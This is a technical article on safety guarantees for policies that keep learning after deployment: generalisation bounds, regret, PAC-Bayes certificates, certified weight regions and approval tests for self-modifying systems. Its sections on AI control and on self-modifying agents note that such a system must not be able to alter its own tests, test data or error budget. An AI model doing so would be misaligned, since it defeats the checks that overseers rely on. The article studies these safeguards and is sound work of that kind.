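# Safety guarantees for policies that keep learning: generalisation bounds, regret and adversarial data

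## The setting: policies, environments, risk and regret

A safety guarantee for a learning system is a mathematical limit on how often, or how badly, the system will fail, together with the assumptions under which the limit holds. Two branches of learning theory produce such guarantees. Statistical learning theory covers systems that their makers train, test and then leave unchanged, and it assumes that the tests resemble what comes afterwards. Online learning theory covers systems that keep changing while they run, and it allows an opponent to choose the data. A system that passes its safety tests and then keeps learning does not fit fully into either branch. Some approaches to this case certify the system and then freeze it, or restrict how far it may change. Others let it change and bound its total losses, its average risk, its breaches of a safety limit or the danger of each action. A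 third group has the system ask a human for help.

Suppose a drone steers itself through 1,000 obstacle courses in testing without a crash. Its makers then deploy it, and it keeps adjusting its steering after every flight, in places chosen by someone else who may want it to crash. What can the makers still promise? Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020) studied part of this problem in *PAC-Bayes Control*. They asked how likely a drone that has flown through a thousand obstacle environments is to succeed in a new one. Their drone stopped learning before deployment, which made the question much easier to answer.

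### Policies, environments and adversaries

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. The drone's policy maps depth readings to steering commands. The environment is everything outside the policy that affects the outcome of one round. Majumdar and colleagues use the word just as broadly, to include an obstacle field, a gust of wind or an object in front of a robot arm. For a chatbot, it would also include a user's request. Every round ends with a cost between 0 and 1. In the safety examples, the cost is 1 if the policy fails and 0 if it does not, so the total cost is the number of failures.

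The statistical approach also needs a source of environments. Environments are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) when each is drawn independently from the same fixed probability distribution. The risk of a policy is its expected cost on a new environment from that distribution, which for the drone is the chance of crashing on the next course. Majumdar and colleagues assume only that the distribution exists and that they have a sample from it, so they don't need to be able to write it down. This is a far weaker requirement than a model of every place a drone might fly, but it is still a strong assumption when someone else chooses the places.

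Instead of assuming a distribution, online learning theorists speak of an adversary, meaning whatever chooses the data. The adversary need not be hostile, or even a person. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, contrasts the weather, which is uncertain but not hostile, with spammers, who change their messages to get past the filter. An oblivious adversary fixes the whole sequence of environments before the first round, while an adaptive adversary picks each one after seeing what the learner has done so far. Lugosi and Neu (2023), in *Online-to-PAC Conversions*, note that i.i.d. data is a mild case of an oblivious adversary, because the draws do not depend on the learner's moves. *Online Prediction in Sub-linear Space* (2022) defines a harsher case, the strong adaptive adversary, which sees the exact probabilities the learner will use for its next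 choice and lacks only the outcome of the draw.

### What a thousand tests can certify

Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest generalisation bound, that is, an upper limit on risk that a tester can compute from observed costs. Fix one policy, run it in n i.i.d. environments and take the average cost. In Seldin's form, with probability at least 1 − δ,

risk ≤ average observed cost + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

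Delta is the permitted probability that the bound is wrong. With 1,000 courses and a delta of 0.01, the logarithm is about 4.6 and the square root is about 0.048. The tester therefore adds 4.8 percentage points to the observed failure rate, so a drone with no crashes is certified to have a risk of at most 4.8%. The policy's risk is a fixed number. The 1% chance of error comes from the random draw of test courses, which might happen to be unusually easy.

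Cutting delta to one in a million raises the margin only to 8.3 points, but reducing the margin to one point at the original delta takes about 23,000 courses. The bound is also looser than necessary for a drone that has not crashed in testing. A policy that crashes on 0.46% of courses would complete a thousand without crashing only about once in a hundred tries, so a direct calculation certifies a risk below half a percent. Hoeffding's margin, however, holds whatever the failure rate, and it covers partial costs as well as crashes.

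The proof is short and worth following because later problems arise from its steps. It bounds the probability that the average observed cost falls short of the risk by a margin of ε or more. We multiply the total shortfall by a positive number λ, exponentiate it, and apply Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity rarely exceeds its mean by a large factor. Because the n costs are independent, the mean of the exponential is a product of n separate means. Hoeffding's lemma bounds each of these by exp(λ²/8), so the probability is at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnε). This bound is smallest when λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). Setting that equal to δ gives the formula.

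Two conditions hold this argument up, and a drone that goes on learning can break both.

The policy must not depend on the test data, because the costs behave like independent tosses of one coin only if nobody used the test courses to shape or select the policy. Seldin warns that a test set stops serving as one once a researcher uses it to pick the better of two methods, because the winner's score is then a biased estimate. If the researcher chooses from a list drawn up in advance, the bound can be adjusted to allow for the choice. Testing 100 candidates on the same thousand courses and keeping the best raises the margin from 4.8 to 6.8 points, because the bound now has to hold for all 100 at once. The margin grows with the length of the list. A drone that rewrites its own steering after every flight may also have no such list.

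The tests and the future courses must also come from the same distribution. Hoeffding's inequality concerns the mean of the distribution that produced the sample. If new courses come from a different distribution, the tester has estimated the wrong mean, and more tests will not help. The distribution can change even without an adversary. Seldin gives the example of a program that predicts congestion on a network link. When engineers use the predictions to reroute traffic, the predictions stop being true. Similarly, people who see a drone pass every morning may start moving things out of its path or into it.

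### Online convex optimisation

Online convex optimisation is a repeated game that does without a distribution altogether. The learner has a convex set of options, meaning that the straight line between any two options stays inside the set. Each of the T rounds runs as follows:

1. The learner picks a point xₜ in the set.
2. The adversary reveals a convex cost function fₜ, which gives a cost for every point in the set. (A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points; a bowl is the usual picture.)
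3. The learner pays fₜ(xₜ) and uses what it has seen to pick the next point.

No learner can keep its total cost low in absolute terms, since the adversary may make every option expensive. Theorists therefore measure regret, the learner's total cost minus the total cost of the best fixed choice in hindsight:

regret = Σ fₜ(xₜ) − min over u of Σ fₜ(u).

The fixed choice u is the comparator. If regret grows sublinearly, meaning more slowly than T, the average regret per round goes to zero. Regret dates back to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951, who disliked the name because he found it "charged with emotion", according to the historical notes in Orabona (2019), *Online Learning*.

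*Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) lists two restrictions the game needs before anyone can prove anything about it. The set of options must be bounded or otherwise structured, since with infinitely many options the adversary could assign a high loss to every option the learner tries while leaving an untried one with a low loss. The losses must also be bounded, or the adversary could make the first round's loss enormous and all later losses trivial, and the learner would never recover from its first mistake. Ruling out such mistakes by assumption is uncomfortable in a safety application.

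Online gradient descent is the standard method. After each round the learner computes the gradient gₜ of the cost function at its current point and subtracts ηgₜ from that point. If the result is outside the set, the learner moves to the nearest point inside. Let D be the diameter of the set (the largest distance between two of its points) and G an upper limit on the length of the gradients. Orabona's proof tracks the squared distance from the learner's point to an arbitrary fixed comparator u.

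Returning to the nearest point of a convex set never increases the distance to a point inside it, so

‖xₜ₊₁ − u‖² ≤ ‖xₜ − u‖² − 2η gₜ·(xₜ − u) + η²G².

A convex function lies above its tangents, which means that fₜ(xₜ) − fₜ(u) ≤ gₜ·(xₜ − u). Substituting this and rearranging gives

fₜ(xₜ) − fₜ(u) ≤ ( ‖xₜ − u‖² − ‖xₜ₊₁ − u‖² ) / 2η + ηG²/2.

Now add up all T rounds. The distances cancel in pairs except for the first and the last, and the first is at most D², so

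regret ≤ D²/2η + ηG²T/2.

The step size η = D/(G√T) balances the two terms and yields a regret of at most GD√T.

Suppose the learner chooses a single number between 0 and 1, such as the drone's cruising speed, and its loss in each round is the distance between that number and the best setting for that round's course. Then D and G are both 1, and the regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 100, or 0.01 per round.

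The proof uses no probability. It holds for every sequence of convex functions with gradients of length at most G, even if an adaptive adversary chooses each function after seeing the learner's current point. The learner makes no forecast, and the future does not need to resemble the past. Its regret is limited because any round in which it does much worse than u also moves it closer to u, and the distance to u is bounded. The proof relies on convexity where Hoeffding's relied on independence. This is a real restriction, since the loss of a neural network is not in general a convex function of its weights.

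### A hundred policies and ten thousand rounds

Whether a drone crashes is not a convex function of its settings either. The usual solution is to let the learner choose at random among N ready-made policies, and to treat the probabilities it assigns them as the point it picks. The set of probability distributions over N options is convex, as Hazan explains, and the expected loss is linear in the probabilities, so the problem fits the game above however the policies work internally.

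The example from here on has 100 candidate policies, which the makers fix beforehand, and 10,000 rounds. In each round the learner draws one policy and flies it. The adversary sets the course without knowing which policy the learner drew. Afterwards the learner finds out which of the 100 policies would have crashed on that course.

That last item, which theorists call full information, is demanding because the drone must replay every course in a simulator with the other 99 policies. Majumdar and colleagues make a similar assumption, that they can evaluate any policy in their training environments. If the drone learns only about the policy it flew, it has bandit feedback, and it must fly some policies that look bad to find out whether they are.

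Hedge is the standard algorithm for the full-information case. It gives all policies equal weight at first. After each round it multiplies the weight of every policy by exp(−η × cost), rescales the weights so that they sum to one, and uses them as the probabilities for the next draw. With η = √(8 ln N / T), its regret is at most

√( (T ln N) / 2 ).

The result comes from Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi's 2006 textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, and *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates it with these constants. In the drone example η is about 0.061, so a crash reduces a policy's weight by about 6% relative to policies that didn't crash. Averaged over the learner's random draws, the regret is at most about 152 failures, or 1.5 percentage points per round. Those draws are the only randomness left in the problem.

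The limit depends only weakly on N. With a million candidates instead of a hundred, it would be 263 failures. The choice of algorithm matters more. Gradient descent on the same set of probabilities has a diameter of √2 and gradients of length up to 10, so its GD√T bound is 1,414. Hedge as described requires T in advance to set η. Chernov (2010), in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*, removes that requirement by lowering the rate over the rounds, but the bound rises to √(T ln N), or 215 failures with a hundred candidates.

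The guarantee holds against an adaptive adversary, provided the adversary cannot see the learner's random draw in advance. *Online Prediction in Sub-linear Space* gives regret of order √(T ln N) for the same algorithm, under the name multiplicative weights, even against a strong adaptive adversary that sees all the weights. Orabona shows why the draw must stay hidden with a two-option example, in which an adversary who knows which option the learner will take makes that one fail and the other succeed every time. In the drone example, such an adversary would build each course so that only the chosen policy crashes. The learner would then fail 10,000 times. These failures are spread over 100 policies, so the best policy has at most 100 and the regret is at least 9,900. The same happens to any learner that chooses by a fixed rule the adversary knows, such as always flying the policy with the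 best record so far, because the adversary can predict its next choice.

Regret is computed from the comparator's performance on the courses that actually came up. An adaptive adversary might have set quite different courses if the comparator had been flying from the start. A separate notion, policy regret, accounts for this.

### Risk is absolute, regret is relative

The two margins, 4.8 points for the tested drone and 1.5 for the learning one, measure different things, so the smaller one doesn't show that the learning drone is safer. The 4.8% is an absolute limit on the chance of a crash, and it applies to the next course and to every later one from the same source. The 1.5 points come on top of the crash rate of the best of the 100 policies. If that policy crashed 100 times in 10,000 rounds, the learner's expected total is at most about 252. If the adversary found courses that defeat all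 100 policies, the learner may crash on every flight and still have a regret of zero.

The regret bound also compares totals only after the last round, and nobody knows which policy the comparator is until then. It implies nothing about round 10,001. This is because, as Cesa-Bianchi explains in his foreword to Orabona's book, statistical risk can't be defined when no statistical source generates the data. The drone's makers wanted to know the chance of a crash on the next flight, but that chance has no definite value for a theorem to bound until the adversary has picked the course.

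## Certifying a policy before use and limiting how it may change

The makers of the drone could stop it from learning. If they test one policy, freeze it and fly it only on courses from the distribution they tested on, they keep their absolute limit on the chance of a crash. If the drone learns in flight, the guarantee is weaker, and an adversary who chooses the courses gains a second way to do harm by influencing what the drone learns. The makers can avoid both problems by improving the drone on the ground and testing it again before it flies.

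*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) describes an initial regime in which medical regulators did not allow an algorithm to change after approval. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed a looser framework, under which a manufacturer states in advance which changes it plans to make and how it will keep the device safe as it makes them.

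Freezing a policy is attractive only if its makers can certify one that is good enough to keep. Hoeffding's inequality is awkward to use for this because the makers can't train on the courses they test on, and robotics datasets tend to be small.

### PAC-Bayes control

Majumdar and colleagues compute the certificate from the same environments used to train the policy. They start from supervised learning, in which a program learns a rule from labelled examples and incurs a loss whenever the rule gives a wrong output. They replace the input with an environment, the rule with the robot's whole run through that environment under a given policy, and the loss with the cost of the run. Any generalisation bound for a classifier then becomes a bound for a controller. The dynamics, sensors and neural network can be arbitrarily complicated, because they are all part of the function that maps an environment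 to a cost.

The bound they carry over comes from PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which applies to learners that choose a probability distribution over policies. The makers fix a prior P₀ before they see any course. After seeing N courses they choose a posterior P, and the robot draws its policy from P. Despite the names, P need not come from Bayes' rule, and the bound holds even if the prior was a poor guess. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the courses,

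risk of P ≤ average training cost of P + √( ( KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ) ) / 2N ).

The first term on the right is the average cost on the training courses of policies drawn from P. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under P of ln(P/P₀), and it accounts for having used the data to choose P. It is zero if the posterior equals the prior. If the prior gives equal weight to 100 policies and the posterior puts all its weight on one of them, it is ln 100, or 4.6. The last logarithm mainly reflects the confidence required, and is about 8.8 for 1,000 courses and a delta of 0.01. These two values give a margin of 8.2 percentage points.

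That is worse than the 6.8 points that the simple correction for a list of 100 candidates gives. PAC-Bayes is more useful when the policies form a continuum, because the simple correction needs a finite list. It also gives a smaller penalty when the learner spreads probability over several policies instead of choosing one. A posterior spread evenly over ten of the hundred policies has a divergence of only ln 10. The square-root form is used for convenience, and for the final certificate Majumdar and colleagues use a sharper form of the theorem. For a policy that never crashed in training, the sharper form lowers the 8.2% to 1.3%.

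To train the robot, they search for the posterior that minimises the right-hand side of the bound. The divergence penalises policies that fit the training courses too closely. For a finite list of policies, the search reduces to a series of convex problems, so they can find the true minimum. For a neural network, they take P to be a Gaussian distribution over the weights and adjust its means and variances by gradient descent. A crash is a yes-or-no event with no useful gradient, so they train on a smooth substitute, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and use actual crashes when they compute the bound.

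All the guarantees in this table hold with probability 0.99.

| Task | Training environments | Guaranteed success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated ground vehicle, 50 policies | 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| Simulated ground vehicle, 50 policies | 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| Drone, 100 policies | 1,000 | 88.6% | 18 of 20 flights |
| Simulated robot arm grasping objects, neural network | 2,000 | 70.6% | 82.0% |

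The guarantee for the vehicle gets closer to the measured rate as the number of courses increases. The robot arm's network succeeded on 78.0% of new objects when the team trained it without the penalty, so in that experiment the penalty improved performance as well as providing a guarantee.

Twenty drone flights are too few to confirm the 88.6% figure, since 18 successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The theorem also covers only simulated courses, because the thousand training courses were simulated. Applying the result to real flights depends on a model of the drone's motion that the team fitted to flight recordings. The drone had no onboard obstacle sensor, so a computer used positions from a motion-capture system to calculate what a depth sensor would have measured.

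The guarantee also applies only to the average over the policies the robot might draw, and some of these may be much worse than the rest. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that users in safety-critical settings may want a single deterministic policy, and leave that to future work.

### Test courses from a different distribution

Suppose the real courses come from a distribution D′ instead of the training distribution D. Majumdar and colleagues can still give a certificate if someone supplies a number B that KL(D′‖D) does not exceed. They use an inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan:

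risk under D′ ≤ B + ln( average of e^cost under D ).

The average inside the logarithm concerns only the training distribution, so after some rescaling the PAC-Bayes bound applies to it.

They tried this on the ground vehicle, with larger obstacles in the test courses than in the training courses. The average obstacle radius went up by 11 centimetres, about 41% of the robot's own radius, which corresponds to a divergence of 0.0819. With 5,000 training courses, they could guarantee 80.3% success under any distribution within that divergence of the original, and they measured about 91.8% on the larger obstacles. The ordinary certificate, which covers only courses from the original distribution, guaranteed 93.0%, so allowing for a modest shift lowered the guaranteed success rate by almost 13 percentage points.

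An unrestricted adversary is far outside this limit. If the adversary presents the same course every time, the divergence is ln(1/p), where p is the probability of that course in training. This is below 0.0819 only if the course made up more than 92% of the training distribution. When obstacle positions vary continuously, any single course has probability zero and the divergence is infinite. A subtler adversary might draw only from the courses on which the policy fails. If these make up 7% of the training distribution, the divergence is about 2.7, more than thirty times the limit, and a limit wide enough to include this adversary permits a failure rate of 100%. The makers also have to assume a value for B, because they can't determine it from the training data.

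### Proofs that cover every environment in a set

Formal verification gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on probability. Developers describe a set of environments and prove that the policy succeeds in every one. The proof holds even if an adversary picks the environment from that set, knowing the policy in full and reacting to everything it has done. This is stronger than searching for disturbances that make a controller fail, because finding none doesn't prove that none exist.

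Interval bound propagation is a common method for certifying neural networks. The verifier replaces each input with a range, for example every depth reading within 10 centimetres of the measured one, and works out layer by layer what range each neuron's output can take. A neuron that computes 2a − b, where a and b both lie between 0 and 1, has an output between −1 and 2, and the next layer takes that range as its input. If the lowest possible score for "turn left" is above the highest possible score for every other command, the network outputs "turn left" for every reading in the range. The computed ranges contain every possible output, but they are often wider than necessary, and the excess builds up with each layer. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, point to tighter methods that take more computation.

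Describing the set is usually harder than verifying it. Majumdar and colleagues note that engineers can often measure the uncertainty in a robot's own motion and sensors, but consider it unrealistic to model every place the robot might go. Some designers instead assume that an emergency manoeuvre, such as stopping or circling, is always available, which can make the robot extremely cautious. Others assume wide gaps between obstacles, which real places rarely have.

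Such a proof also stops applying as soon as the policy changes, because the verifier computed the ranges from one set of weights and a single learning step alters those weights.

After an update, the makers can recompute a PAC-Bayes certificate by replaying the original thousand courses with the new posterior. They need no fresh courses, and it doesn't matter who supplied the data for the update, because the theorem holds for all posteriors at once, however they depend on the training courses. But the margin widens as the policy keeps learning and the posterior diverges further from the prior. With 1,000 courses, the margin passes 100 percentage points once the divergence reaches about 2,000, as it does when 4,000 network weights each move by one standard deviation of the prior. The recomputed certificate still applies only to the original distribution of courses. PAC-Bayes bounds for dependent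 data exist, but they limit a different quantity.

### Certifying every new version

The makers can also test each new version on fresh courses, but they have to allow for accumulating error. If they certify ten versions at a delta of 0.01 each, the chance that at least one certificate is wrong can approach 10%.

One remedy is to allow version k an error probability of only δ/(k(k+1)). Since 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), these probabilities never add up to more than δ, however many versions follow. Version 10 gets δ/110. With 1,000 courses and δ = 0.01, its Hoeffding margin is 6.8 points, compared with 4.8 for a policy that the makers certify once and freeze. Even version 1,000 has a margin of only 9.6 points. Collecting courses is a greater burden than the wider margins, because the makers must draw a new 1,000 after freezing each version. Keeping the margin at 4.8 points for version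 10 would take about 2,000 courses.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies this schedule to systems that modify themselves. A modification is accepted only if a test indicates that it beats the current version on a fixed measure, and the paper proves that the probability of ever accepting one that is not an improvement is at most δ. The system may choose each modification after seeing all earlier results, because the proof only needs each test to be valid given what came before it. However, each test uses up its share of δ even when the modification fails, and the system must not be able to alter the tests, the test data or the record of how much δ has been used.

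In a demonstration with an image classifier, Wu and colleagues accepted a first modification that raised accuracy by 11.9 points. They rejected a second, which had looked 0.4 points better during development but showed no gain on 25,000 fresh comparisons. They note that an ordinary test at the 5% level would also have rejected it. In a numerical benchmark where they knew the true quality of every version, adopting whatever passed a quick screening led to at least one bad change in 76.5% of runs. Their procedure made no such errors but needed nearly nine times as many evaluations as the screening. Testing every change at a flat 5% level also made none, with slightly fewer evaluations than their procedure. The procedure's shrinking schedule is backed by a theorem but has yet to show a practical advantage over the flat 5% rule.

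It also makes small improvements hard to accept. For a gain of a given size and at most 512 comparisons, the chance that Wu and colleagues' test accepts falls from 28.7% at the 5% level to 4.6% at the level it would use on the tenth attempt. No test could exceed 14.6% at that stricter level. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves a more general lower bound on the number of evaluation runs, which applies to any procedure that keeps its error rate low and still accepts a real improvement at least half the time, whichever tasks it picks and whenever it stops.

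*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated a series of updates to a medical algorithm. When the approval rules had no guarantee on their error rates, the updates regularly led to "bio-creep", a gradual decline in quality through changes that each pass their own test. Rules with such a guarantee limited bio-creep while still approving most of the useful updates.

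All of this assumes that the data stay i.i.d. throughout, as *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* stresses. Deploying a new version can itself break that assumption. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) adds a correction for the shift that each change causes, and its system rejects doubtful changes, indefinitely if necessary. According to Wu and colleagues, the combination as a whole has not yet been proved safe. An adversary who waits for version 10 to pass before choosing the next course is harder still to handle, because the fresh tests measured performance on a distribution that the adversary need not follow.

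### Certifying the training data

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) shows why checking the data that goes into each update, without testing the resulting policy, gives a different and weaker assurance. The method starts with a fixed collection of recorded runs, some safe and some unsafe. A model trained on comparisons between short clips scores every run, and the method keeps the runs with the best scores. It then uses a random sample of 200 runs, each labelled by whether it exceeded its cost budget, to certify that at most 25% of the kept runs are unsafe. The probability of issuing a false certificate is at most 10%. Finally, a policy learns to imitate the kept runs.

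The resulting policies kept their average cost within budget on twelve of fifteen simulated tasks, although the procedure issued a certificate on only four and otherwise fell back on a cautious selection without one. On one of the three tasks that went over budget, a simulated swimming robot, only 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, well within the 25% limit, yet the policy that imitated them had an average cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. When Haroon and Fleming trained policies only on runs that had stayed within budget, the policies still exceeded it on three of twenty tasks. The two researchers attribute this to runs that had only just stayed within budget and to errors in the imitation.

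The finished policies were certified separately from the data, by running them and recording whether each episode went over budget. Across the fifteen tasks, this put the chance of exceeding the budget at 22.4%, compared with 62.7% for policies that had imitated all the recorded runs. A bound on average cost certified ten of the fifteen tasks. A policy has to be certified again after each retraining, whereas a certificate for the data is available before any policy exists and stays valid for later training on the same data.

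### Keeping updates inside a certified region

The makers can avoid testing every version if they certify a whole region of policies in advance and keep the drone's policy inside it. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) does this by applying interval bound propagation to the network's weights instead of its inputs. The inputs stay fixed while each weight varies within a range. These ranges form a box around the original weights, and the method looks for a large box in which every network meets the required standard. The makers can then use any training algorithm. If an update would take a weight outside its range, the method moves that weight back to the nearest end of the range.

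The guarantee holds for every possible set of update data, including data chosen by an adversary. Hoeffding's inequality accounts for the finite test sample by adding a fixed margin. Interval propagation gives each test example one worst-case loss for the entire box, so a single application of the inequality covers every policy in the box, provided the makers did not use those examples to shape it. With 1,000 examples and a delta of 0.01, the margin is again 4.8 percentage points, however many updates follow. It is difficult to find a box that is both large and safe. Because the computed ranges widen with depth, the box may leave the early layers of a deep network little room to change. In experiments with language-model embeddings (the numerical summaries of text that such models produce), Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained and updated only a single linear layer on top of the embeddings.

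SafeAdapt extends the method to policies that act over many steps. Engineers write a rule that marks an action as unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe state on the next step. The algorithm uses this rule to list every state in which some action is unsafe, then looks for the largest box within which the policy's most probable action is safe in all of those states. A state with m safe actions passes the test if the network gives them a combined probability above m/(m+1). The most probable safe action then has a probability above 1/(m+1), while all the unsafe actions together have less than that, so a policy that always takes its most probable action must take a safe one. This holds for every policy in the box and every state on the list, so the guarantee doesn't depend on where the robot starts or which states it passes through.

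Anisimov and colleagues tested this on small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid to a goal without falling into holes. They trained it on one layout, let it adapt to a second with the holes in different places, and then returned it to the first. After ordinary retraining, the agent avoided the holes in one run out of ten and never reached the goal. With elastic weight consolidation, a standard method that penalises changes to important weights, it avoided the holes in six runs and reached the goal in three. With SafeAdapt, it avoided them in all ten and reached the goal in nine. All three methods had learned to reach the goal on the second layout every time. On an eight-by-eight grid, the restriction limited how well the agent adapted, and SafeAdapt's success rate on the new layout fell to 88%, while the other two methods stayed at 100%.

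The theorem requires a finite number of states, which a grid has but a drone with a continuous depth sensor does not. It also assumes that the engineers have marked every unsafe action and that the starting policy passes the test. Most seriously, SafeAdapt certifies only that the agent will still avoid the old holes in the old layout. It gives no certificate for the new layout the agent is adapting to, and the box may not even contain a policy that reaches the goal there.

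## Using regret in place of a bound on risk

A certificate lapses when the drone leaves the distribution, or the set of environments, that its makers certified it for, but a regret bound still holds. In *Online guarantees and AI control*, an essay on the website Arbital, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues for relying on such bounds. He compares two guarantees that a designer might assume for a prediction system. Under the batch guarantee, once the system has trained on enough examples, its expected performance on a new example from the same distribution is almost as good as that of the best fixed predictor in some comparison class. The online guarantee has no condition on the distribution, and the system's total performance on any sequence of examples is close to that of the best fixed predictor in the class.

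Christiano considers the batch guarantee more or less impossible to apply rigorously, because data collected after training normally follows a different distribution. He thinks the online guarantee is almost as easy to achieve, and the example of the 100 policies supports him. Suppose the makers fly all 100 on 10,000 i.i.d. courses and keep the one that crashes least. Its expected risk exceeds the lowest risk among the 100 by at most √(ln N / 2n), which is 1.5 percentage points. The bound on Hedge's average regret over 10,000 rounds is the same, even if an adversary chooses the courses.

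He also concedes that both models are crude, and that an online guarantee is not a good description even of an algorithm designed to have one. For a safety case, the most important weaknesses are that the comparator may be unsafe and that the failures may come all at once.

### Safe comparators and bad weeks

A limit of 152 failures more than the best policy is only reassuring if the best policy is safe on the courses that come up. The makers can ensure this by adding a policy that never takes off. If the loss counts only crashes, this policy has a total loss of zero, so Hedge's expected number of crashes is at most 152 in 10,000 rounds, whatever the adversary does. But under this loss, no policy that flies can do better than one that stays on the ground. If the makers add a loss of 0.1 for every round spent on the ground, the grounded policy's total loss is 1,000 and the limit on expected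 crashes rises to 1,152. Regret therefore gives a useful absolute limit only when the list includes a safe fallback with a low total loss.

The timing of the failures is a separate problem. If the 10,000 rounds are spread evenly over a year, the drone makes about 192 flights a week. Suppose 50 of the policies suit calm air and the other 50 suit wind. During the first 51 weeks, which are calm, the wind policies all crash on the same 150 courses and the calm-air policies never crash. In the last week, which is windy, the calm-air policies crash on 150 of the 192 courses, while the wind policies complete them all.

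When the wind arrives, Hedge gives the wind policies only about a ten-thousandth of the total weight, and the two groups don't have equal weight until the calm-air policies have crashed 150 times. The learner's expected number of crashes that week is about 139, although half the policies on its list would have had none. Its regret for the year is about half a crash, because every policy finishes the year with 150 crashes and the learner with about 150.5.

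Adaptive regret is the standard reply. It is the largest regret over any interval of consecutive rounds, measured against the best policy for that interval alone. In the example it is at least 139. Hazan and Seshadhri introduced adaptive regret in 2007, according to *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning Achieves Uniform Discounted Regret* (2026).

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, bound it with a small change to Hedge. After each ordinary update, the learner takes a fraction α of every policy's probability and shares the total equally among all N policies. No policy's probability can then fall below α/N, so a long run of failures can't put a policy out of reach. The proof treats the first round of an interval as a fresh start, except that the comparator may begin with a probability of α/N instead of 1/N. With the best α and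 learning rate for intervals of up to τ rounds,

regret on every such interval ≤ √( (τ/2) ln(eNτ) ).

For 100 policies and a week of 192 flights, this is about 32 crashes, compared with 139 in the example. To achieve this, the learner has to halve a policy's weight after a crash instead of reducing it by 6%. Over the whole year this makes the learner overreact, and by the same analysis its limit against a single fixed policy rises from 152 failures to about 925.

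The limit also becomes looser, relative to the number of flights, as the interval gets shorter. A learner tuned to a single day of 27 flights may have up to 11 more crashes than that day's best policy. For three flights in a row, the limit is greater than three, so the learner could crash on every flight and still be within it.

Later algorithms cover intervals of every length without being tuned to a particular length. *Online Learning with Gradient-Variation Interval Regret* (2026) explains that, for general convex costs, the 2007 bound was of order √T on every interval, however short, where T is the length of the whole run. This makes the bound useless for a week within a long run. Strongly adaptive regret, introduced in 2015, requires the bound to shrink with the interval. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning with Time-Varying Movement Costs* (2026) gives the best known rate as order √(τ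 log T) for an interval of length τ.

A learner with the best possible regret on every interval can still fall short of the best possible regret against a comparator that switches policies during the run. Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026) give instances of this in *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret*, disproving what many researchers had conjectured.

### When actions change later conditions

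All these bounds take the sequence of courses as given, even if the drone's flights influence which courses come next. Movement costs are a mild example of such influence. The learner incurs an extra loss for changing its choice, so its loss in a round also depends on the previous round.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, treat the general case. They let the cost in round t depend on the learner's whole history, fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ). Ordinary regret compares this with fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y), the cost of a situation that could never arise, in which the adversary has reacted to the learner's real moves but the learner has somehow played y in this round. Policy regret uses what would have happened if the learner had played y from the start:

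policy regret = expected Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y).

Policy regret can be much larger than ordinary regret. Suppose a neighbour watches the drone's first flight, which goes well. If the drone used policy 7, which crosses the neighbour's garden, the neighbour hangs nets across every later course, and all 100 policies would crash on each of them. If it used any other policy, the neighbour leaves the courses clear. If the learner starts with policy 7 with probability p, the expected number of crashes is p(T − 1). Ordinary regret is zero, because all 100 policies would have had the same result on each course. Policy regret is p(T − 1), because the drone would never have crashed if it had flown policy 8 throughout.

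A learner that picks its first policy uniformly at random from the hundred can expect about 100 crashes in 10,000 rounds. If the neighbour instead hangs the nets after all but one of the possible first choices, the learner can expect about 9,900.

This example proves that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an adversary with unlimited memory. Every learner must start with some policy, so at least one policy has a positive probability of being chosen first, and the adversary can base its rule on that policy. Learning doesn't help, because the learner makes the mistake before it has any data. A crash that destroys the drone has the same structure.

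A learner can even achieve low ordinary regret by behaving badly. Arora and colleagues imagine an adversary that always makes every option fail in the round after the learner takes a particular action. A learner that keeps repeating this action fails almost every time, but its regret stays constant because all its comparators fail too.

An adaptive adversary can make a learner do worse in the long run than a fixed policy would have done, even without holding its first move against it. EXP3 is the counterpart of Hedge for a learner that sees only the loss of the policy it used. An adversary can copy EXP3's calculations and set each policy's loss equal to the probability EXP3 gives it. The probabilities then even out, so with 100 policies the learner's loss stays at about 0.01 per round. If the learner instead used any single policy throughout against this adversary, its total loss would grow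 sublinearly.

### Batching against an adversary with a short memory

Arora and colleagues obtain a positive result by limiting the adversary's memory. An adversary with memory m sets each cost from the learner's current action and the m actions before it. The learner can exploit this by changing its mind less often:

1. It divides the run into batches of τ rounds, with τ greater than m.
2. At the start of each batch it draws one policy and uses it for the whole batch.
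3. At the end it feeds the average cost of the batch to an ordinary algorithm, as if the batch had been one round.

After the first m rounds of a batch, the adversary remembers nothing but the current policy, so the costs are what they would have been if the learner had always used it. Earlier choices affect only those first m rounds, and distort the comparison by at most m per batch. If the ordinary algorithm has regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, then

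policy regret ≤ τ R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

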